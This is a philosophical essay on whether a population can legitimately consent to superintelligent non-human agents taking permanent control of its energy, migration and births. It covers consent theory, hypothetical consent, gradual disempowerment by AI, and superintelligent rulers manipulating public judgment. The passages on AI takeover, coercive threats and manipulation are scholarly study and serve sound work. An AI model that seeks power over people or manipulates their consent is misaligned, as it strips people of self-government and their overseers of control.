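# Can a Population Legitimately Consent to a Course Set by Superintelligent Non-Human Agents?

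## The question, a worked case and the basic terms

Political philosophers have long asked what gives some people the right to rule others, and one of the oldest answers is that the ruled agreed to it. John Locke, writing in 1690, held that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). Later theorists have looked for other foundations, but nearly all had human rulers in mind. A newer question is whether a population could, by consenting, make it legitimate for far more intelligent non-human agents to set its course. The agents could in principle be of any kind, but artificial intelligence has made the question practical. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that leaders of major AI laboratories expect superintelligent systems within years, and that some researchers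 think it impermissible even to build such systems without the consent of humanity as a whole.

### The worked case

Suppose a population of 8 million adults and 2 million children faces a 30% chance that all of them will die within 20 years. A group of superintelligent non-human agents, the proposers, offers a plan that would cut the chance to 3%. The population has 90 days to accept it. Under the plan, the proposers would permanently have the final say over energy, migration and births.

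If only survival counts, accepting is the better choice. It reduces the expected number of deaths from 3 million to 300,000, although in practice either everyone dies of this cause or nobody does. The deadline is harder to defend. If the danger stays constant from year to year, the chance of catastrophe is about 1.8% in any one year and under 0.5% in any 90 days. Another year of deliberation would therefore add a real risk, but a modest one compared with a permanent transfer of power. Proposers who insist on 90 days need to give the population a further reason, such as a steeply rising danger. Control over births would also let the proposers influence who belongs to the population in a hundred years.

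People tend to judge such an offer differently depending on where the danger comes from and what else the proposers could do about it. So the case has four versions:

1. The danger is natural, and the proposers can help only through the plan.
2. The proposers themselves threaten the harm. If the population refuses, they will expose it to the 30% risk.
3. A third party makes the threat. The proposers have no part in it and offer protection on the terms of the plan.
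4. The danger is natural, and the proposers could remove it at trivial cost to themselves. They refuse to do so except on these terms.

The population has the same options in every version, with the same odds, and would have to give up the same things. Anyone who thinks its agreement counts for more in version 1 than in version 2 must therefore base that view on what the proposers have done. In a real case, agents' willingness to threaten ten million people for power would also be some evidence of how they would use that power, but the fixed figures of 30% and 3% leave that evidence out.

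### What consent does

Consent is an act that gives someone else a permission or right they would otherwise lack. In the Ethics Centre's examples, consent determines whether entering a home is trespass or hospitality, and whether a medical procedure is battery or welcome help. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, likens this effect to magic because a nod can remove a barrier to what someone else may do.

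Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, describes consent as releasing someone from a duty. A hairdresser has a duty not to cut your hair, and your consent lifts it. If you agreed only because the hairdresser threatened you with the scissors, the hairdresser still has that duty. Consent is valid when it changes what the other party may do. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, express the same idea in terms of rights. On their account, an act is valid consent to something if and only if, by that act, the person waives her right against it. The waiver is usually narrow. A patient who lets her doctor draw blood has not agreed to let anyone else draw it, or to let the doctor hug her.

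Consent can also make an act less wrong without making it permissible. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, gives the example of boxing. Someone may think boxing so harmful that punching an opponent is wrong even when both boxers have agreed to fight, but still much less wrong than punching a stranger. Similarly, the population's consent might make what the proposers do less wrong than conquest without making the plan legitimate.

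Consent in the worked case covers much more than consent to a haircut. The population would be agreeing to whatever the proposers later decide about energy, migration and births, and nobody can describe most of those decisions in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, bioethicists usually disapprove of such open-ended consent and want patients to keep making decisions as treatment goes on. The same entry contrasts the sale of a car, which the seller cannot undo by changing her mind, with invasive treatment, which doctors must normally stop if the patient changes hers. The plan is as final as the sale, but it intrudes on people's lives about as much as the treatment.

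### When consent is valid

Medical ethics has the most developed account of what makes consent valid. The usual conditions are competence, information, freedom from duress, and an act that expresses the consent.

A person is competent if she is able to make the decision in question. When a patient is not competent, someone else decides for her or doctors follow instructions she left earlier. The ten million people in the worked case include two million children, many of whom would need others to answer for them. This is one of several difficulties in counting a population's answer.

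Writers disagree about how much a person must know to consent. Millum and Bromwich require only that the person understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party proposes to do. Others also require an understanding of the serious risks. An example in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* shows why the dispute matters here. Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer, hears a careful explanation of the risks of an experimental vaccine and happily joins the trial. A week later he says the vaccine must be safe because a doctor is giving it to him. A population that accepted the plan because its proposers are so clever would have reasoned much as Miguel did.

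Duress is pressure from a threat or danger that leaves a person no acceptable alternative to agreeing. If a 30% chance of extinction is not an acceptable alternative, then all four versions of the case involve duress. But duress in this broad sense does not always cancel consent. A patient who will die without an unpleasant drug can still validly consent to taking it. The source of the pressure also seems to matter. In Enoch's examples, a thug threatens to beat a man. If the man pays him off, the thug gains no right to the money, but if the man hires a bodyguard, he owes the bodyguard the fee. The bodyguard case involves third-party duress, in which the threat comes from someone other than the party who receives the consent. Philosophers disagree about why the two cases differ, and so about which kinds of duress the condition rules out.

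Finally, the person has to do something that expresses consent. A signature will do, as will silently holding out an arm to a nurse with a needle. Privately approving of the plan would not be enough, and neither would 90 days of silence, unless the population had a convention that silence means yes.

### Legitimacy, authority and good results

Legitimacy is the moral permission to make and enforce decisions for a population. The sociologist Max Weber used the word differently, for people's belief that a regime has the right to rule. By his measure, a plan that everyone came to admire would be legitimate however its proposers had won that admiration. Polling can measure such a belief, but it can't settle whether anyone has the moral permission. Authority is the further power to give people duties by telling them what to do. Deciding well is different from both, and everyday life has examples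 of each of the three without the others.

A host may hide a drunk guest's car keys and keep them hidden when the guest protests. This is a small case of permission to enforce a decision, but the guest acquires no duty to obey and does no wrong by looking for the keys. The host acted permissibly even if the guest slips on the ice while walking home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* gives a similar political example of an army that occupies a territory in a just war. The army may be justified in coercing the inhabitants, who may be equally justified in trying to escape it.

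Authority can exist without permission to use force. For example, members of an amateur choir have a duty to sing at their conductor's tempo because she set it, even when she has chosen badly, but she may not lock the doors to keep them at rehearsal.

Good results can come without either. Suppose a neighbor who is brilliant with money gets into your bank account without asking and doubles your savings. You are richer, but the neighbor had no right to do it. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, would answer such an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from knowing better to having the right to command the "expert/boss fallacy."

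In the worked case, the fall from 30% to 3% is a good result, but it does not by itself settle whether the proposers have legitimacy or authority. They could have legitimacy without authority. They could then permissibly run the power stations and enforce their limits on births, but a couple who evaded the limits would not have broken any duty to obey them.

### What superior intelligence adds

People already live under rulers and officials who know more than they do. Few voters could set an interest rate, for example. Rost uses central banks to show why this is tolerable. Legislators, with economists on their staff, can see whether inflation has met its target, question the bankers about it, and replace the people in charge. These checks depend on what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Rost argues that theories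 of legitimacy have relied on this parity without stating it because until now it has always held.

The population cannot check the proposers' plan. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is opaque, because people lack the tools to inspect it, from reasoning that is incomprehensible, because people could inspect every step and still not follow it. Better tools may fix opacity. Rost expects a superintelligent ruler's reasoning to be incomprehensible, since its advantage comes from thinking in ways that people cannot, but concedes that if the reasoning is only opaque, the problem is one of engineering. Either way, on day 90 the population would have little evidence for the 3% figure besides the proposers' word.

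The population also cannot resist. Rost's test case is far milder than the plan. It involves a superintelligent system with a limited mandate that comes up for regular renewal, and human institutions may override the system. Rost argues that even there, a formal right to override is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. The same problem applies to the vote on the plan, because if the proposers could impose the plan anyway, a no vote would hold only for as long as they chose to respect it.

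The proposers may also steer the population's judgment. Rost observes that a superintelligent ruler could anticipate and shape the measures people would use to assess its record. The proposers would have at least as much opportunity to influence people before a vote, since they would choose which facts to present, in what order, and to whom.

These difficulties make one another worse. A patient who cannot follow her doctor's reasoning can get a second opinion or go elsewhere, but the population has no second group of superintelligent advisers to consult. Rost allows that several such systems checking one another might change the analysis. Rost is also writing about continuing rule, so part of the argument might not apply to a single decision. The population could first test the proposers with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Success would be good evidence of the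 proposers' ability, but much weaker evidence of what they intend to do with control over births in fifty years' time.

### Four positions

Philosophers' answers to the main question fall into four groups, which disagree even about version 1, where the proposers have threatened nobody and withheld nothing. The first group holds that only actual consent makes rule legitimate, so the proposers may rule only those who have validly agreed. The second holds that hypothetical consent is enough, so the plan is legitimate if people would accept it under suitable conditions, or ought to accept it, whatever they actually say. The third holds that the proposers may rule if people who follow their directives do better, by standards that already apply to them, than they would by deciding for themselves. The fourth holds that no consent could be enough, because a people has no right to hand over permanent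 power that it cannot control, much as nobody can become a slave by agreeing to it.

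## The view that only actual consent is enough

On this view, the plan is legitimate only if people have actually agreed to it, no matter how much good it would do, and even if every sensible person would have accepted it. Locke gave the view its classic form, and the American philosopher A. John Simmons is its best-known modern defender.

### Natural freedom

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke starts from the claim that people are by nature free, equal and independent. He concludes that a ruler can acquire the right to command an adult only through that adult's own consent. People may found a state among themselves because this leaves everyone else as free as before, but they may not enroll outsiders or even their own children. A father's promises do not bind his son once the son is grown, because the son is then as free as the father was.

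Equality here means that nobody starts out with more jurisdiction than anyone else. Locke bases it on the claim that "creatures of the same species and rank" have the same natural advantages and faculties. That wording makes Locke harder to use against the proposers, who belong to a different species and might claim a higher rank. Locke thought that humans could use lower animals for their own purposes, and the proposers could claim a similar standing over humans.

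Locke's remarks about children suggest a reply. A child is under a parent's authority until the "age of discretion" and is free from then on. A person who has passed this threshold does not lose her freedom because someone else is much wiser. If freedom requires only enough reason to run one's own life, the adults in the population have enough, however much more the proposers have. The reply is less secure if the threshold depends on how hard a person's decisions are, because a sufficiently dangerous world might then put the whole population back in the position of children.

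### Simmons on justification and legitimacy

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy. A state is justified if it is of a morally acceptable kind and better than having no state. It is legitimate if it has the exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them obey, and to coerce them if they don't. Legitimacy in this sense includes authority as well as permission to use force. A benevolent dictatorship might be justified without being legitimate.

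Simmons compares the state to a business. An insurance company may be efficient and charitable and offer excellent terms, but it can't bill you for a policy you never bought. Simmons thinks that, likewise, neither a good state's virtues nor its usefulness to willing members gives it a right over the unwilling. In the worked case, the fall in risk from 30% to 3% is a strong reason to accept the plan and perhaps a reason not to sabotage it, but it gives the proposers no rights over those who decline.

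Followers of Immanuel Kant disagree, because they hold that people who live side by side cannot have secure rights without a common legal order, so each person has a duty to enter one. Simmons answers that a state can protect its willing members even if a few peaceful individualists or pacifists stay out. That answer is weaker in the worked case if the limits on births work only when every couple keeps to them. A couple that refused would then be making the plan fail for everyone else, as well as turning down a bargain.

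As an exception, Simmons also allows that people can owe a state obedience if accepting membership is the only way to fulfill some other duty. The parents of the two million children have a duty to protect them. If the plan were the only way to do so, Simmons's rule might require the parents to accept it. In version 4, the proposers could easily remove the danger, and the plan is the only way to protect the children because the proposers have made it so.

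Consent theory allows some help without consent. Simmons notes that in a crisis anyone may push away a drowning swimmer who is about to swamp an overloaded lifeboat, and that even an illegitimate government may punish rapists. By the same reasoning, agents who could deflect a dangerous asteroid would not need the population's permission. But this reasoning covers only what the emergency requires while it lasts, which is far less than a permanent say over births.

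According to Simmons, a ruler can be legitimate for one person and illegitimate for another. If five million of the eight million adults validly accepted the plan, the proposers would have a right to rule those five million and nobody else. Locke let majorities decide, but only within a community that each member had agreed to join.

By this standard, Simmons concludes, no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects. A critic could object that if the population's present government has no right to rule either, the plan would merely replace one illegitimate ruler with another. Simmons replies that illegitimate states are not all equally bad. They violate rights more or less widely and severely, and some do enough good to deserve support. The proposers' rule might do that much good but still violate rights widely and severely, because it would be permanent and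 would reach into decisions about having children. Still, someone who requires actual consent can't treat its absence as a special defect of rule by non-human agents.

### Express and tacit consent

Few people have ever sworn allegiance to their government. Locke dealt with this by distinguishing express consent, which a person declares, from tacit consent, which a person gives through conduct. He held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its highways tacitly consents to obey its laws. That duty ends when the person gives up the land or leaves, but someone who has expressly joined a commonwealth remains its subject for as long as it lasts, unless it expels him. By these rules, a person who signed the proposers' plan would give up more than a neighbor who merely went along with it.

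Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, argues that most of what Locke calls tacit consent isn't consent. Consent is a deliberate act, and Locke's traveler on the highway usually has no idea that she is agreeing to anything. Much of consent's appeal as a basis for political duties is that nobody can inherit such a duty or acquire it by accident.

Simmons does think that people can consent by staying silent. Suppose the chairman of a company board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. If the members say nothing, they have agreed. Simmons gives five conditions for taking silence this way:

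1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows it.
2. There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

A chairman who asked objectors to signal by cutting off an arm would violate the last two.

The proposers might announce that they will treat 90 days of silence as consent. With enough publicity and a simple way to object, they could meet the first four conditions. The fifth is harder to meet, because refusal leaves people with a 30% chance of death. Simmons's examples involve penalties that someone imposes for objecting, so version 2 clearly fails this condition. Version 1 is less clear because the harm comes from nature, and the answer depends on what counts as duress.

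*Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis 2017) defends Locke by reading his text as a lawyer would, taking tacit consent to be a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which other evidence can rebut. This makes Locke's highway example less strange. But the presumption is reasonable only if people who did not agree would probably have behaved differently, and people with nowhere else to go may be unable to do so.

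### Hume's ship

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued against the contract theorists in *Of the Original Contract* that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Even in the English revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people decided the succession for nearly ten million. Hume agreed that consent was the best foundation a government could have, but thought that hardly any government had it.

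Hume also denied that living in a country amounts to tacit consent. People can consent only to what they believe depends on their choice, and most believe that they owe allegiance by birth. Many also have no real choice about leaving, such as a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared such a peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning, so staying aboard does not show that he accepts the captain's rule.

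Hume concluded from this that the duty to obey must have some other basis. He argued that society could not survive if people disobeyed the government or broke their promises. Both duties rest on the common interest in society's survival, so there is no point in deriving one from the other.

Simmons accepts much of Hume's evidence but concludes that most governments lack the right they claim. Frank Dietrich, in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, likewise argues that Hume shows only that hardly any state passes the consent test, not that the test is wrong. Simmons and Hume disagree more deeply about common opinion. Hume held that it is the only standard for moral questions, so a theory that condemns the practice of all nations must be wrong. Simmons replies that people often come to believe in the rights of anyone who holds irresistible power over them. His argument seems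 stronger when the rulers are superintelligent, because they could shape the common opinion to which Hume appeals.

Hume thought that the first governments rested on consent. He reasoned that people are so nearly equal in strength and ability that no chieftain could have subdued a multitude alone. Superintelligent agents could do so, so their coming to power without a fight would not show that anyone had agreed.

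Hume's ship analogy fits only some people in the worked case. Adults who vote for the plan choose before it begins, even if they do so in an emergency, and whether their consent is valid depends on the danger they face and what they know about the plan. Those who vote no are closer to Hume's passenger, because the proposers would control migration and so could stop them from leaving. Locke expected people who were unhappy with a government to be able to start a new one in some empty part of the world, but they cannot do that if the proposers' reach extends everywhere.

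The children, and everyone born later, would have had no vote. Hume observed that if humans replaced one another a whole generation at a time, as butterflies do, each new generation could choose its own government. Because human generations overlap, there is no natural moment for a fresh choice. Locke's solution was for each person to consent separately on coming of age. To meet that standard, the proposers would have to ask every new adult for as long as the plan lasted. Otherwise, a century after the vote, almost no one they ruled would ever have agreed to the plan.

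Asking again would help only if people could say no. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that any adult who dislikes them may leave with all his property. The political theorist Joseph Tussman thought that a formal choice of this kind could make staying a real sign of consent, even if leaving was unpleasant. Simmons doubts this because, even if a state helped poor people to emigrate, they would still have to leave behind their homes, families and friends, which would be a disaster for many of them.

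The population would need a region outside the proposers' control, with its own energy supply and its own rules about births. People who moved there might still face the original danger, unless the proposers protected them too. If no such region is possible, the Lockean conclusion is that the proposers must leave refusers ungoverned. According to a review of Simmons's later book *Boundaries of Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, minorities trapped inside a state do not become its rightful subjects against their will.

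### Consent by drift

The plan at least sets a date by which people must answer, but control could also pass to non-human agents without one. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI could lead to "gradual disempowerment." People influence economies and governments partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human participation to function. As AI replaces human labor and thinking, both kinds of influence may weaken, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

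Competition could drive this process. The longer version of the paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), quotes an earlier account in which institutions automate to work faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies. A bank might let an AI system approve small loans and later large ones, and a finance ministry might let one check the budget and later write it. Each step could be sensible, yet after twenty years officials might be signing budgets they could not understand or replace.

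Locke might count this as consent. He describes the earliest kingdoms as growing out of families in much the same way. Children grew up under their father's rule and found it easy, and everyone went along with it "till time seemed to have confirmed it." They set no limits on the ruler because they had no experience of rulers who abused their power. Locke adds that people looked harder at where political power came from and how to restrain it only when later rulers abused it.

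Hume tells a similar story, in which a chieftain stepped in during particular emergencies. Because this was useful, it happened more often, and people got into the habit of obeying. Hume calls their acquiescence voluntary "and therefore precarious," meaning that the chieftain could not count on it. Gradual disempowerment could end with people unable to withdraw their acquiescence, which would then no longer be precarious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes dependence on AI and temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic means of regaining their influence. As long as they have such means, their continued use of the systems is at least weak evidence that they accept the arrangement.

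Under Simmons's conditions, drift is not tacit consent. Nobody tells people they are being asked to agree to anything, so there is no period for objections and no deadline. What people do authorize is also too narrow, since a million people who let an AI system do their taxes have not authorized it to set tax rates. And if competition is strong enough, a company that refuses to automate may go bankrupt, which would also violate the fifth condition. Davis's approach is more favorable to drift, since decades of willing use might create a presumption of consent, though people could still rebut it by objecting.

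Money and markets also spread without a vote, as a defender of drift could point out, but people can still regulate them, and neither issues commands. The defender might do better to appeal to fairness or gratitude instead of consent. Simmons suggests that people who enjoy a government's benefits may owe it something on those grounds, whether or not they have consented. In the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's version of the fairness argument, they owe this duty to the others who have accepted burdens under the same rules. An AI system running the scheme would not obviously be one of those others.

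How far drift would go is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people might keep enough influence to take back what they had delegated.

### Calls for public agreement

Some opponents of superintelligence want people to make the choice before such systems exist. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent the development of AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than humans. He allows that people may eventually choose to build more independent systems, which might resemble wise and powerful benefactors. But he wants that choice made "deliberately by humanity as a whole," not by default in a race between companies and nations.

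The timing makes sense if, as Aguirre expects, superintelligent systems will be uncontrollable, because a refusal after they arrive might then have no effect. Aguirre asks for less than Simmons does in another respect, because the proposal is for people to act through their governments. If those governments have no authority over most of their subjects, they cannot consent for them, but they could still have good reasons to stop a dangerous project, much as anyone may push the swimmer away from the lifeboat.

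Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. In October 2025 the institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably." The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. An undated count on the Statement's website put the total at 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

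Even twice that number would be a tiny share of the world's population, but the signers are asking for a ban and do not claim to give or refuse consent for anyone else. The Statement does not define "strong public buy-in," though a large majority in a referendum would presumably qualify. On Simmons's view, that referendum would not give superintelligent agents any right to rule the people who voted against them. The condition is also about building such agents, and a population might agree to that without agreeing to obey them.

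### Why a poll is not consent

The Statement's organizers also commissioned a poll. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% favored the status quo. The results are worded slightly differently in a comment posted under plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, where the 64% feel that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and the 5% support "fast, unregulated development." Someone could want proof of safety without thinking that the public should have a veto, so the poll is better evidence of support for the Statement's first condition than for its second. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans, a similar share, 63%, favored preventing superintelligence.

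Simmons distinguishes consent as an attitude of approval from consent as an act that changes people's rights and duties. A citizen can admire her government without having agreed to anything, and a man can agree to a contract he dislikes. People who answer polls like these are reporting an attitude. They do not intend to give anyone a right by answering, and nobody has told them that their answers could do so.

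Poll respondents also cannot consent for people outside the sample. Suppose pollsters question 1,000 randomly chosen adults from the population of 8 million, and 90% say they like the plan. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so this is good evidence that roughly 7 million adults like it. But the poll does not give the proposers permission to rule any of them, including the 900 respondents who said they like the plan.

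Indoctrination can also produce approval. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, gives the example of a brainwashed political prisoner who comes to feel exactly the obligations his tormentors insisted on. A poll would count this prisoner's approval like anyone else's. Superintelligent agents might manipulate a vote through similar indoctrination, but a consent theorist can say that manipulated consent is invalid.

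Polls can still help show whether a fair vote on the plan would be likely to pass. They can also rebut a claim of tacit consent, since it is hard to presume that people have silently agreed to a plan most of them tell pollsters they oppose. But on the view of Locke and Simmons, the proposers must ask each person and get a yes, so people do not have to show that they object.

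## The view that it is enough that people would or should agree

When a patient arrives unconscious after a car crash, doctors operate based on what she would say if they could ask her. Some philosophers think that the agreement people would give under the right conditions can also justify political power. If so, the proposers would not need a yes from each of the eight million adults. But the proposers can ask these adults, so anyone who relies on hypothetical consent has to explain why it should count when a real answer is available, and perhaps even when that answer is no.

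### Rawls and the veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance." They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own sex, wealth, talents, religion or generation. Nobody in this "original position" can deliberately choose principles that favor herself, so Rawls thought that whatever they agreed on would be fair. He argued that they would secure equal basic liberties for everyone, including political liberties such as the vote, before they turned to wealth and opportunity.

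Rawls designed the original position for choosing principles, but one can also ask whether the people in it would accept the plan. Whoever they turn out to be, they would rather face a 3% chance of catastrophe than a 30% chance. Rawls thought they would compare the worst outcome of each option, but this rule, his best known for such choices, does not favor the plan because extinction is possible either way. However, he recommended the rule for choices without reliable odds, and the odds are given in the worked case.

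The permanent control is much harder to accept from behind the veil. A person there might turn out to be someone born two hundred years after the vote, when the danger is long past but she still has no say over energy, migration or births. Rawls allowed a society in bad conditions to limit equal liberties, but only as far as this prepares for a time when everyone can have them. Emergency powers for 20 years might meet that condition, but permanent ones could not.

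Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, set out in *Political Liberalism* (1993), is roughly that political power is proper only under a constitution whose essentials one can reasonably expect all citizens, as free and equal people, to endorse. A plan that only lowered the risk would pass easily, since people of every religion and party want their children to live. The plan's control over births would probably fail, because many people have reasonable religious or personal objections to it. The plan would also take final power away from the citizens, and holding that power jointly is part of what Rawls meant by calling them free and equal.

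### Scanlon and reasonable rejection

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon looks for principles that no one could reasonably reject. He holds that an act is wrong if any set of such principles would forbid it. The people he imagines know who they are. Estlund explains in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005) that each of them judges a proposal by her own reasons but does not press those reasons unreasonably. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so that many small complaints do not together outweigh a single large one.

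In version 1, the danger is natural and the proposers can help only through the plan. A ten-year-old girl has a very strong objection to refusing the plan, because refusal would leave her with a 30% chance of dying young instead of 3%. A woman whom the proposers would forbid to have a child has a strong objection to accepting it. But she faces the same danger as the girl, and if the only alternative is no help at all, it is hard to see how she could reasonably reject the plan. If the proposers could lower the risk just as much and then give up their powers, she could reasonably reject the permanent plan, since nobody would have to die to satisfy her. The verdict in version 1 therefore depends on whether lowering the risk requires permanent control.

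In version 4, the proposers could remove the danger with trivial sacrifice but will do so only in return for power. Scanlon held that people must prevent very bad outcomes when this requires only a slight sacrifice, because nobody could reasonably reject a principle that requires it. The proposers would violate that principle. The verdict here rests on their demand for control, and a larger danger would only make that demand worse.

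Scanlon's standard is stricter than asking whether everyone *could* accept the plan, since one reasonable parent might accept it and another reasonable parent might refuse. Estlund (2011), *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, makes the stricter standard a condition on political justification, which requires that there be no possible reasonable objection, including objections that nobody holds yet. Estlund's reason is that people change their minds, so what a citizen believed in college should not settle what others may impose on her in middle age. This counts heavily against the plan, which would hold people and their descendants to the answer those people gave in one 90-day period.

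### Estlund and wrongful refusal

Estlund also thinks that some refusals to consent are void because they are morally wrong. The person who refuses then comes under the authority just as if she had agreed to it, which Estlund calls normative consent. Consent theorists already treat consent as void if the person gave it under duress or in ignorance, but they let every refusal stand, however bad the reasons for it.

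Estlund's main example is a plane crash. A flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells Joe, an unhurt passenger, to do as she says, and Joe refuses. If authority always required consent, Joe would escape hers by behaving badly, which Estlund finds implausible. Joe must sometimes obey even when she is wrong. If she sends him for bandages when it would be wiser to look for fresh water first, he should still get the bandages unless the stakes are especially high, because she is in charge.

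Estlund's 2011 reply lays out the argument for democratic states in nine steps, which in simpler words are these:

1. If a person's refusal of an authority is void, she stands toward that authority as she would if she had consented.
2. Her consent would have established the authority.
3. So a void refusal leaves her under the authority.
4. A refusal is void if it is wrong.
5. So a wrongful refusal leaves her under the authority.
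6. If nobody asked her, her silence keeps her free only if a refusal would have kept her free.
7. So her silence does not keep her free if refusing would have been wrong.
8. Refusing the authority of a competent democracy that meets certain further conditions would be wrong.
9. So people in such a democracy are under its authority whether or not they have consented.

Step 1 is a definition, and Estlund assumes steps 2, 4, 6 and 8. He uses steps 6 and 7 to answer the objection that people cannot have refused wrongly if nobody asked them. He says that if their refusal would have been void, asking them would have given them only an empty choice.

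The proposers would have to replace step 8 with the claim that refusing *them* would be wrong. The plane crash example partly supports this claim. If the danger is real and only the proposers can organize the response, a voter who refused to follow any of their instructions might be acting as badly as Joe. But Joe's duty covers only the emergency. If the attendant also claimed authority over his household from then on, he could refuse that without doing wrong.

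Estlund's own case for step 8 is also hard to transfer. He argues that citizens have a duty to promise obedience because disobedience does so much damage, citing an official estimate that tax evasion cost the United States $353 billion in 2001. Henry Richardson had objected that in an established democracy, mutual trust might secure enough obedience without any promise. Estlund replied that many lawbreakers think they are justified, and could hardly think so if they had promised to obey. But a promise matters only to a ruler who depends on willing cooperation, so this reason for consenting becomes weaker the more able the proposers are to enforce every limit by themselves.

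If refusing would still be wrong, the proposers would have authority but not permission to use force. Estlund insists on this because some refusals clearly still count even when they are wrong. If a person wrongly refuses to lend a friend her car, it is still wrong for him to take it, and the same is true of refusing sex. By contrast, if one roommate never lets the other play the stereo, her objections eventually stop counting. Estlund admits that he cannot fully explain the difference, but he holds that "normative consent permits nothing." A couple might therefore have a duty to obey the limits on births even though the proposers had no right to enforce them.

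Estlund uses the same restriction to answer Edmundson (2011). In *Consent & Its Cousins*, Edmundson imagines a wealthy man who wrongly refuses to give five dollars to a destitute man, and doubts that we should treat the money as given. Estlund agrees that we should not, because treating it as given would permit the poor man to keep it from its owner, and normative consent creates only duties to obey.

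Other critics doubt that consent helps explain why Joe must obey. They suggest that if lives are at stake, he must obey for that reason alone. Estlund replies with the example of a driver who asks her passenger to follow her instructions about caring for the car. The passenger can see that refusing would be very rude, perhaps rude enough to be wrong, without thinking that the driver already has authority over him. So a person can have a duty to accept someone's authority even if that authority doesn't already exist.

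Frank, in *Against Normative Consent*, goes further, arguing that if Joe already has a duty to obey the attendant, his consent is superfluous, and if he has only a looser duty to help, he may choose another way of helping. Suppose neighbors have each agreed to lend out one garden tool a month. A neighbor must lend something, but her consent still settles which tool. If the agreement had already named the hedge trimmer and the hour, she would have nothing left to consent to. Manson, in *Normative Consent Is Not Consent*, similarly argues that Joe has mistaken his situation for one in which his agreement matters, rather than made a void refusal.

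Frank's argument weakens this view most in the worked case. The adults' duty to protect their children is loose, so they could meet it by accepting a 20-year plan, or a plan that left births alone, if the proposers offered either. If Manson is right, the proposers should stop talking about consent and argue that the good they would do directly gives them authority.

### Yudkowsky and coherent extrapolated volition

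Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, approached hypothetical agreement as a design problem, asking what the makers of a superintelligent AI should have it do if they could control what it did. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured further together.

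Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B. In a harder case, Fred plans to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people. A close look at Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The AI would estimate each person's volition from a detailed model of their mind, including how their opinions would change after a year of thought or fifty years of growing up.

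Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. *Spread* is how unpredictable it is what the person would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a result at a short distance once she heard the explanation, but at a long distance she would find her own supposed wish incomprehensible.

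People's extrapolated wishes may also conflict. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so a simple majority does not settle conflicts. Where wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open. It should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people toward one particular future, and if the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop and call a programmer or shut down. The part of the plan that concerns survival would meet these rules more easily than the part that controls births. Almost everyone wants to survive, and few people would need that wish explained to them, but permanent control over births is a narrow and specific future that would need very wide agreement.

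Later in the same paper, however, Yudkowsky worries that the rules would make it too hard to correct the programmers' first attempt, and he makes them optional. He also concedes that if 80% of humanity were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declines to add a bill of rights because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone else.

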